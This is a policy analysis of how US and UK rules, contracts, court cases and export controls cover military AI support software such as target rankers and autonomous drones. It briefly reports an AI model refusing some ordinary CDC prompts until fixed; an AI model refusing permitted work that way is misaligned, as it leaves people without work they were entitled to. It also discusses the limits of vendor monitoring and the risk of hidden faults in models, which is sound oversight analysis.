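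Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to complete a written assessment of its purpose, benefits and likely failures, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It had to examine the data, or obtain an adequate description if a vendor would not share the training data, and then test the system in realistic conditions. Where practicable, an evaluator from outside the development team had to check the system for its planned use. Operators needed training in how the system fails, and the agency needed procedures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

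These rules were demanding for software that does not fire weapons, though the framework allowed waivers and gave outsiders no right to enforce it. Agencies had 180 days to comply, until late April 2025, so the safeguards applied for a little over thirteen months before President Trump rescinded them. The war in Iran began during that period, and according to NOTUS, troops in that war could use advanced commercial models to help identify likely targets. It is not publicly known whether anyone assessed those models under the framework.

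### The missing replacement

NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which must include the framework because it existed to carry out part of NSM-25. The ethical principles predate NSM-25 by more than four years and do not depend on it. The administration justified the rescission in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) by saying that NSM-25 had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum has no comparable framework for protecting rights.

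That is true of the memorandum itself, but it ordered a successor. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), working with the Committee on National Security Systems, had 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, with implementation and reporting requirements. No such policy was publicly known by early December, though one may exist in restricted form. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days.

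Two documents could be mistaken for the replacement. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out how the same committee works, but it is about cybersecurity. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8, but that guidance is about using AI to build software.

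Under the 2024 arrangement, every federal use of AI fell under either the framework or OMB's rules for civilian systems. The current civilian rules, in memorandum M-25-21, do not cover national security systems. The framework is gone and has no known successor, so neither set of rules appears to cover the ranker.

The statute that defines national security systems excludes routine administrative and business applications, including logistics, so a program that orders boots and tinned food would normally come under the civilian rules. The supply planner would not, because it forecasts demand from a list of planned targets. That list would be classified, and a system protected for classified information counts as a national security system whatever its function. The boot-ordering program may now be subject to more written AI policy than either the supply planner or the ranker.

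In the meantime, NSPM-11's general requirements apply to all AI that the national security agencies adopt, whether or not it is part of a weapon. One requirement is controllability, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". For the ranker, that would mean staff can see what it recommended, find out what happened afterwards, and change the system if needed. The requirement does not limit how often the ranker may be wrong.

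### Testing under the January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth's January memorandum called for the armed forces to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". Two of its provisions bear directly on testing. According to War on the Rocks, the memorandum created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute, including testing requirements. It also required the department to adopt frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI, within 30 days of their release, and left the method to later guidance.

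The board's power matters for support software because the Pentagon itself wrote most of its testing rules for such software. For example, Pentagon officials wrote the December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, so they can waive it. They can in principle also waive Directive 3000.09, but Congress requires notice when the department grants a waiver under that directive. The notice requirement does not cover a waiver of tests for the ranker.

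The 30-day rule is easier to defend for the detector than for the ranker. AI models improve quickly, so slow testing may leave an analyst with a year-old model that misses tanks a new one would find. If the department keeps a good set of test images, it can test a new detector in an afternoon. A new model inside the ranker is harder to evaluate because testers would need to learn whether officers notice its mistakes. That requires having officers use it, preferably while an opposing team tries to fool it, and a month is a short time to do this.

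Congress has imposed one testing duty that the board has no power over. The defence act for fiscal 2026, signed on December 18, 2025, requires a standardised framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, and guidelines for buying future ones. LawAI considers this one of the act's most notable AI provisions, along with one for a steering committee of senior officials to make policy on evaluating and reducing the risks of advanced AI. The duty applies to models whether or not they are in weapons. However, an assessment of a model can miss faults in the surrounding system, such as a screen that displays only the ranker's top ten entries.

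NSPM-11 also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI, due on October 3, 2026. Two White House officials review the methods before publication, which is required only "where appropriate".

### Does decision support need a legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. States must do this when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it, before they use it.

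The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. American legal reviews rest on the Pentagon's law-of-war policy, DoD Directive 2311.01, which requires them for weapons. A lawyer advising a party to the protocol can argue that the ranker needs review as a means or method of warfare, even though it is not a weapon. A Pentagon lawyer has a weaker case for requiring a review, unless the ranker and the guns count together as one weapon system.

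One argument for review is that "means or method" in the treaty ought to cover something beyond "weapon". Another is practical. Suppose a brigade whose howitzers and shells all passed review years ago starts firing at whatever the ranker places first. The brigade has changed how it chooses what to attack, but a review limited to weapons would not cover that change. If the ranker often mistakes ambulances for supply trucks, the brigade will shell ambulances even though its guns are still lawful.

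Opponents can answer that many things affect whom an army attacks, including maps, binoculars and staff training, and that lawyers cannot review them all. Article 36 also suits weapons better than software that ranks targets. A reviewer can find a poison gas shell unlawful however carefully the crew aims it. A ranked list harms nobody until someone acts on it, so a reviewer would nearly always find the software lawful if officers check the list's entries properly. Commanders and their legal advisers already have to make those checks for each attack.

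The second objection is weaker than the first. Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", so it allows answers that depend on use, and a reviewer who says "lawful if checked" can specify what checking requires. The review could also set the terrain in which the error rate is tolerable, or the minimum evidence an officer must see. Such conditions would help a commander more than a bare approval. Answering the first objection requires a limit on which software is reviewed. A workable limit would be to review only software whose output identifies particular people or objects to attack. That would include the ranker and exclude the supply planner. It would also exclude the workstation detector, unless its boxes went directly onto a strike list.

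A military can adopt such a boundary without settling the treaty question. The US Air Force began requiring legal reviews of cyber capabilities as well as weapons in 2011, so its lawyers did not have to decide whether each piece of code was a weapon.

### The Senate's fiscal 2027 provisions

Congress may regulate military support software by statute. On June 8, 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both senior Democrats on defence committees, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Two days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a defence bill that largely follows that act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority agreed to include the language in the base text. The text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI.

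The committee's text would require appropriate levels of human judgment, the standard already in Directive 3000.09, and would make that standard somewhat more specific. Systems would need human supervision, ways to intervene or stop them, fail-safes that allow manual control, and enough monitoring data for the people in charge. They would also have to keep records of target selection data and logic. A new repository would collect reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work against adversaries who adapt, although the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

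Several of these requirements fit weapons better than software. The Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) describes a requirement for a manual override until an AI system is about as reliable as a crewed one. An override has a clear meaning for a drone in flight, but for the ranker it could only mean rejecting an entry, which officers can already do.

The records would help more. If a strike hit the wrong vehicle, investigators could use them to find out what data the ranker used, which version of the model was running and how it scored the alternatives. Its "logic" would be harder to record, because a neural network's scores do not come from a sequence of readable steps. Investigators would also want to know how long the officer looked at the entry, which a log covering only the machine would not show.

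It is unclear how far the provisions extend beyond weapons. The Coons-Reed bill's official title refers to the review and verification of "autonomous weapon systems and artificial intelligence capabilities", which suggests wide coverage, but the sponsors' summary describes a framework for AI-enabled autonomous weapons. Accounts of the committee's text also differ. NOTUS reports that it would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, while Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to apply lethal force without that judgment. They could both be accurate if the clause covers both activities. The ranker helps to plan attacks, so the ban NOTUS describes would cover it, but the one Bloomberg Law describes might not, because the guns apply the force.

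The duty to use human judgment therefore probably applies to the ranker, but it is less certain that the other provisions do. NOTUS links the incident reports to autonomous weapons, and the review that the bill would write into law is the one already in the directive. The word "systems" in the record-keeping rule may or may not include the ranker. The supply planner appears to fall outside all of these provisions, unless someone argues that forecasting ammunition for planned strikes is part of planning them.

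Other senators drew the boundary more plainly. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would govern "high-consequence decisions", which include "lethal targeting support", according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly's *S. 4682* (2026) concerns autonomous weapons, and Senator Adam Schiff's *S. 4697* (2026) covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

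| Bill | Stated subject | Does it reach the target ranker? |
|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | High-consequence decisions, including lethal targeting support | Yes |
| Kelly, S. 4682 | Autonomous weapon systems | Probably not |
| Schiff, S. 4697 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems | Only if it counts as part of a weapon system |
| Coons-Reed, S. 4707 | Autonomous weapon systems and AI capabilities | Probably |
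| Committee defence bill, S. 4784 | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Probably for human judgment; unclear for records |

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date six months later. That is a fair reason to keep technical detail out of law, but a weaker objection to requiring records, which would make sense whatever model the ranker used. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 rewrite of the directive, thinks Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions to use force.

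The bill has made little progress since June. The committee approved it by 18 votes to 9, as Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reports, and sent it to the full Senate on June 15. BillTrack50's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists no action after July 23, when senators withdrew a motion to begin considering it. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version by 44 to 12 on June 4, according to MeriTalk. The two chambers would still have to agree on a single text for the president to sign.

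A stalled defence bill does not mean its provisions have failed, because defence acts often become law through another bill. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* records that the fiscal 2026 act was S. 1071, which began as a measure to remove one man's remains from a military cemetery in Texas. The stalled bill's AI provisions could still reach the president the same way, but negotiators could just as easily drop them.

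### Britain's general rule

Britain's Ministry of Defence has rules for AI that apply whether or not it is part of a weapon. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, dates from November 2024 and covers AI across the department, from office software to robotic and autonomous systems. It would apply to a British supply planner, the ranker and both drones, without anyone first having to decide what counts as part of the weapon system.

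JSP 936 puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. These resemble the American principles but come with more procedures for applying them. Each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess and manage ethical risks throughout a system's life, and riskier projects need more senior approval. A low-risk supply planner can therefore be approved with modest paperwork, while the ranker needs approval from more senior people, even though neither is a weapon. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Britain must also carry out Article 36 reviews, which JSP 936 does not replace.

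JSP 936 is departmental policy, so ministers can rewrite it without asking Parliament, much as Trump could discard the American framework. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it applies only to systems that contain AI. Software that ranks targets using hand-written rules, like those in the support systems of the 1970s, could fall outside it if officials read "artificial intelligence" narrowly, even if officers trusted the software as much as they would an AI system.

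## What limits can procurement rules and contracts set?

JSP 936 and the American policies bind officials, but suppliers can also ask for limits when they sell. Two limits in one company's terms led to litigation that began in March 2026 and has not ended.

### Buying software and buying weapons

The Pentagon buys through several acquisition pathways, each with its own approvals, documents and tests. Ships, aircraft and missiles usually take the major capability pathway, where senior officials decide at fixed milestones whether a programme may continue. By law, a major weapon must complete realistic operational tests before it goes into full production. Software has had its own pathway since 2020. Teams using it must get a usable version to users within about a year and then keep releasing improvements, with testing spread across the releases. A programme on this pathway does not count as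 a major defence programme, whatever it costs, unless a senior official decides it should.

The acquisition pathways do not separate support systems from weapons. The software pathway has a separate track for code embedded in weapons, so it could cover both the target ranker and the area-search drone's guidance software. The drone would still need its two senior approvals, because Directive 3000.09 applies however the Pentagon buys a weapon. The ranker would need neither approval. Its developers might change it every few weeks, so it would also lack the natural checkpoint that a production decision provides for a missile.

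Civilian agencies follow two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. M-25-21 governs how they use AI, and M-25-22 governs how they buy it, directing them to write contracts that avoid dependence on one vendor, protect government data and let the agency monitor performance. Neither applies to national security systems, which include equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes. Both drones are therefore national security systems, as are the supply planner, the image detector and the ranker, so federal buying rules treat all five test systems alike. Under NSPM-11, the new policy for national security systems should stay as consistent with M-25-21 as is appropriate, so some civilian safeguards could extend to support software.

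### Maven becomes a program of record

The Maven Smart System shows that procurement status settles little about a support system. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make this Palantir platform a program of record, which has its own place in the multi-year budget. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of the fiscal year, September 30. In the memo, which DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, Feinberg wrote that the change would provide "stable funding and resourcing" and let the department integrate Maven everywhere.

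Feinberg's order also moved all oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. That office had been paying for the licences and running the text functions, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the computer-vision models, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The Army manages the contracts, and the memo promises rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for performance, Bloomberg (2026) reports.

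Becoming a program of record does not make Maven a weapon. CSIS lists computer-vision detections, target management and AI-enabled planning among Maven's functions, so one product contains something like both the image detector and the target ranker. The new status does not bring either under Directive 3000.09, or trigger senior review or a weapons legal review. The promised testing standards could matter more than the directive or either review, if they also cover how officers use the software.

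The new status may eventually affect the legal question, though. The argument for not counting a ranker as part of the weapon system depends on gun crews being able to manage without it, and that argument weakens if every headquarters plans its strikes in Maven and staff stop practising other methods.

### What Anthropic accepted and refused

Maven also includes Claude, an AI model made by the US company Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance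 of Americans.

Anthropic was thus willing to supply most kinds of support autonomy, and it drew nearly the same line on weapons as the directive. The main difference is that the directive requires a review of autonomous weapons, while the contract prohibited them. An officer approving entries on the ranker's list would probably not have breached the contract, even by going through the whole list in twenty minutes. To claim a breach, the company would have had to argue that such quick approval amounts to autonomous warfare.

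Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, the company was concerned that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Better models and good test results could remove the first objection, but they would not resolve the second and might strengthen it.

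### From "any lawful use" to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude to be used "for all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum then required "any lawful use" wording in all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

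Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no other vendor had raised them, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation would imply that Claude endangers national security, while using the Act would imply that national security depends on it.

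Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth declared the same day that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote the four-page memo justifying it. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

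The exclusion applied to all uses. The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days, so a dispute over autonomous weapons also put at risk the use of the same model for intelligence summaries and planning.

### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts on March 9.

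| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, as the majority read it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims; designation set aside | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
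| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic sought a rehearing on October 13 |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising the government and had denied it a fair process. It also read section 3252 as covering covert acts, not a supplier arguing openly over terms. The Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic not to tamper with a future version.

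The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 act more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's central point, that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks could therefore qualify as a risk even if its intentions are good. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought words like "sabotage" elsewhere in the definition limited "manipulate" to deceptive acts. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation.

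The rulings are compatible on the statutes, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. They are harder to reconcile on free speech. The California judge found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions, whereas the D.C. majority found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

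The designation under the 2018 act remains in force. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, while the petition was pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

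### Who should set the limit?

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses force but not a software company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". A commander under missile attack could also hardly wait for a supplier's decision. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

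Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows how its product fails and may decline to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company proposed the limits because it knew how its models fail, not to second-guess how the department ran operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On this view, the company had no veto because the Pentagon could buy a model without the limits from someone else.

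That answer works well before a purchase, but less well once a model is part of Maven and takes months to replace, because the limit then binds people who may have no ready alternative. The accountability argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms and end the contract, but a blacklist needs a further reason. The D.C. majority's reason was that Claude was also inside contractors' products, and examining each use separately would have meant delay and expense. A month earlier, the California court had rejected the Pentagon's own argument about subcontractors, finding that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to deal with them and that nothing in the record explained why those rules were inadequate.

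### OpenAI's clause and the directive

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. The first two resemble Anthropic's limits, but the contract's wording on weapons is narrower than the red line. The department may use the system for all lawful purposes. It may not let the system direct autonomous weapons on its own, but this ban applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

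The clause therefore refers back to Pentagon policy, which requires less than the clause implies. The 2023 directive requires only appropriate human judgment, so if the area-search drone passed both senior reviews, the department could say that no policy required human control and that the clause did not apply. OpenAI could answer that "appropriate judgment" is a form of human control, but even under that reading, the clause would forbid only what the directive already forbids.

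OpenAI says a change in policy would not loosen the contract, because the text refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that it would, because courts normally read "lawful" to mean lawful when the parties perform the contract, and parties who want to freeze the law at the date of signing say so explicitly. They cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which the Supreme Court read savings banks' agreement to comply with "all applicable statutes" as a duty to obey later laws too. Charlie Bullock of LawAI also told them that the department can change its own policies whenever it wants.

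The contract does cite the directive by date, January 25, 2023, which is OpenAI's best evidence. Howard and Versweyveld read the sentence with the date as a description of current policy that creates no duty. A court might be reluctant to ignore the date, so the 2023 testing standards could conceivably survive a revision. But the date appears only in the sentence about testing, not in the clause on human control. The revision Trump ordered in June could therefore change what OpenAI's contract allows without a renegotiation.

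The court cases Howard and Versweyveld rely on show that a government cannot sign away its power to make law, but they do not show that an agency is unable to promise to use a product less widely than the law permits. A clause that ruled out autonomous weapons outright would not depend on the directive, so revising the directive would not change what the clause means. Anthropic's limit was of this kind, and the surveillance language OpenAI added on March 2 comes closer to it. That language bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and specifically covers commercially acquired personal data, although it too opens with a reference to applicable law.

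OpenAI also relies on how it deploys its models. They run only in the cloud, on servers where the company operates its own safety filters, and it does not install them on devices such as drones. OpenAI says that a model would have to be installed on such a device to power a fully autonomous weapon. That is true of a drone that must keep working under jamming, but a drone with a working radio link could receive its targets from a model on a distant server.

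| System | Anthropic's two limits | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Supply planner | Allowed | Allowed |
| Image detector | Allowed, except in an autonomous weapon | Allowed in the cloud, not on a drone |
| Target ranker | Probably allowed | Allowed if an officer approves the strikes |
| Operator-assigned drone | Probably allowed | Not on board |
| Area-search drone | Ruled out | Not on board; by radio link, depends on Pentagon policy |

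Both sets of terms allow the supply planner and the ranker, and neither specifies how carefully the officer must check the ranker's list. Less is known about other suppliers. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* mentions classified deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business AWS but doesn't give their terms. Under Hegseth's January memorandum, those deals should contain the "any lawful use" wording.

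### NSPM-11's two contract provisions

In June 2026 the White House made the Pentagon's position general policy. NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their missions depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether approval would allow only modification or all of these acts. The Next Web interprets the exception as covering all of them.

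This provision fits Anthropic's arrangement well, because the company had no technical means of stopping the Pentagon from using Claude, only a promise from the customer. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with it, because OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters and can update them. If a filter rejected a headquarters' request during an attack, the company would have prevented the use of a system that soldiers depended on. OpenAI could avoid this problem by having the government approve its filters in advance, but the Pentagon would then help decide which requests they blocked.

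The second provision requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. This includes work the companies do as subcontractors. An agency can terminate for default, which treats the supplier as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

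Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, describes this as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies may well apply it that way, but the text is less direct. The policies it refers to do not mention "any lawful use", and one of them forbids unlawful surveillance. A supplier that states a limit before signing and never interferes with a running system could argue that it has not violated them. An agency could reply that a contractual ban also prevents use, since a supplier can threaten to sue or withdraw.

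*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* contains separate assessments of NSPM-11 by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, distinguishes control of a deployed system, which the memorandum gives the government, from the question of what the system may lawfully do. He thinks the authority to set limits on use belongs with Congress. An act of Congress would avoid the weaknesses of both kinds of contract, because the Pentagon could not rewrite it and a supplier could not trade it away to win a sale.

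### What a vendor can see on a classified network

A use limit also depends on someone noticing when a customer breaks it. Once Anthropic hands over a model for the Pentagon's classified systems, it cannot view the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything. For this reason, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the limits "purely contractual." If a unit had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from a contractor, an insider or the press.

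Something similar happened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Bot Mutiny recounts media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software working, although a supplier that cannot see how customers use its model has to ask them.

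Training gives a company more influence than monitoring does, because the company can train a new version of a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on this kind of influence, reasoning that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and so must keep accepting new versions that Anthropic has trained. The Pentagon tests each version before use. These tests should reveal refusals of ordinary military requests, but they might miss a deliberately hidden fault.

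OpenAI should be able to see more, because it runs its own filters and has staff with security clearances working alongside the users. It says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, and that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. A filter has a reasonable chance of catching a request to steer a drone into a vehicle. But a request to rank forty vehicles by military importance looks the same whether an officer will study the answer or another program will send the top entry straight to a launcher, and that program may run on a network OpenAI can't access. The image detector's requests are even harder to judge, because each contains just a picture and an instruction to mark the vehicles, and a relief team looking for trucks stranded by a flood could send the same request.

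## How do export controls sort weapons from support software?

A supplier that cannot tell a flood-relief request from a targeting request has similar trouble deciding which export rules apply to its software. It has to decide before delivery, because exporting an item without a required licence can be a crime. The US has two sets of rules. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover everything on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most other goods, software and technology, including dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

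Both regimes classify an item mainly by what it was designed for, how well it performs and who will receive it, and seldom by how autonomous it is. Directive 3000.09 does not change this, because it sends foreign sales of the weapons it covers through the existing approval processes.

### The Munitions List

An exporter checks the Munitions List first, and Commerce's list only if the item is not there. *The United States Munitions List* (eCFR, 2026), current to July 9, covers autonomy most directly in a note on ground vehicles. A vehicle that meets the technical criteria is on the list regardless of "the manner of control of the vehicle (e.g., manual, remote, or autonomous)".

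The aircraft category works similarly. It covers aircraft with or without a pilot, and two of its entries fit armed drones. One covers drones specially designed to incorporate a defense article, the ITAR's term for anything on the list, and the other covers aircraft that carry weapons or are designed to deliver munitions or otherwise destroy targets. If officials decided that a drone that dives on its target was a missile, the missile category would cover it instead. The operator-assigned drone and the area-search drone therefore need the same kind of licence from the same department, although only one of them needs senior review under Directive 3000.09.

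Some entries mention automation. The list includes radar that can tell a tank from a car by its structure, networks of ground sensors that detect and classify targets automatically, and flight controls that reroute an aircraft around threats without pilot input. It has also covered large underwater vehicles built to run without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles. The Federal Register (2025) records an exemption for some of these because they suit scientific research and certain commercial work, and CM Trade Law reports that a further rule narrowed the entry, effective October 19, 2026. These entries mostly concern sensing and movement, which are support functions under Directive 3000.09 unless they form part of a weapon.

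### "Specially designed"

Many entries apply only to items "specially designed" for some purpose. Section 120.41 of the ITAR defines the phrase in two stages. The first covers any item whose development gave it the properties that meet an entry's criteria, and any part, accessory or software for use in or with a defense article. The second releases parts and software on several grounds. For example, it excludes ordinary screws, as well as software that its developers intended from the start for both listed and unlisted products, if they have documents from the time to prove it.

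The list gives aircraft parts as an example. It controls parts specially designed for certain named aircraft, including the F-35 and F-22 but not the F-16. A part common to the F-35 and F-16 falls outside that control, but a part common only to the F-35 and F-22 may fall inside it.

Two identical programs can therefore have different classifications. A route-finding program written for both parcel companies and armies can qualify for release even when an artillery unit uses it, while the same code written only for artillery might not. Directive 3000.09 also relies on developers' intentions, but about how a weapon will operate rather than which products the software was meant for.

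### Software on the Munitions List

The ITAR control most software based on the hardware it supports. Nearly every category covers technical data "directly related" to the articles it lists, and technical data includes software. The maker of the area-search drone therefore needs a licence to export its classifier and to send any later update to a foreign buyer.

Two entries for military electronics can also cover decision-support software. One covers command, control, communications and intelligence systems specially designed to "integrate, incorporate, network, or employ" certain defense articles. These include howitzers, so a system built to send them fire orders fits well. Fire control systems have a separate entry with no "specially designed" condition. The target ranker is therefore probably on the Munitions List, even though Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover it.

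Software directly related to a system covered by the entry counts as technical data, so a seller would gain little by arguing that the entry covers only "systems or equipment" and that a program sold without hardware is neither. The seller would do better to split the product. A general platform for combining data, developed for hospitals and insurers as well as armies, could go through Commerce. Only a small module connecting it to the guns, which a competent buyer might write itself, would need a licence from State.

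The other entry covers software specially designed for intelligence purposes that analyses, and produces information from, the electromagnetic spectrum. The ranker uses intercepted signals, so this entry could apply to it as well. According to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026), a revision that took effect in December 2014 left out the references to software and analysis, and officials then realised that exporters might think intelligence-analytics software had come off the list. The department restored the words as a temporary measure in July 2015 and has repeatedly extended it, most recently to August 30, 2028. If the temporary wording lapsed, the department could still argue that the shorter text covers such software, but an exporter would have a much better case that it does not.

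An image records light, which is part of the electromagnetic spectrum, so a literal reader might apply this entry to an image detector built for intelligence analysts. But officials do not seem to have relied on it for imagery software in general, since Commerce created a separate control for some of that software in 2020.

### Drones that swarm

The Munitions List comes closest to controlling autonomy itself in its entry for drone flight control and vehicle management systems "with swarming capability". According to eCFR, drones have this capability if they interact with each other without human input to avoid collisions and fly in formation, and either adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment" or, if armed, coordinate targeting.

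The entry does not contain the words "specially designed", so the releases for dual-use software do not apply. Most drone light shows should still fall outside it, because each drone follows a precomputed path. But if the drones in a search-and-rescue swarm divide a hillside among themselves and redivide it when one fails, they are adapting to their operational environment, and on a literal reading their control system is a military item. The manufacturer would have to ask the State Department for a formal ruling on which regime applies, though it might well get a sensible answer.

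Suppose an operator selects ten vehicles, and ten armed drones divide the vehicles among themselves to attack. Under Directive 3000.09, the drones are semi-autonomous because a person chose every target. Under the Munitions List, their control system has swarming capability because the drones coordinate targeting without human input. The swarming entry does not apply to the area-search drone because it operates alone, although under the directive it is more autonomous than the ten drones.

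The entry also affects unarmed aircraft. A swarm controller on the list is a defense article, so a surveillance drone specially designed to carry one is on the list too. By contrast, Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed platforms, no matter how autonomous they are.

### Commerce's list and end-use rules

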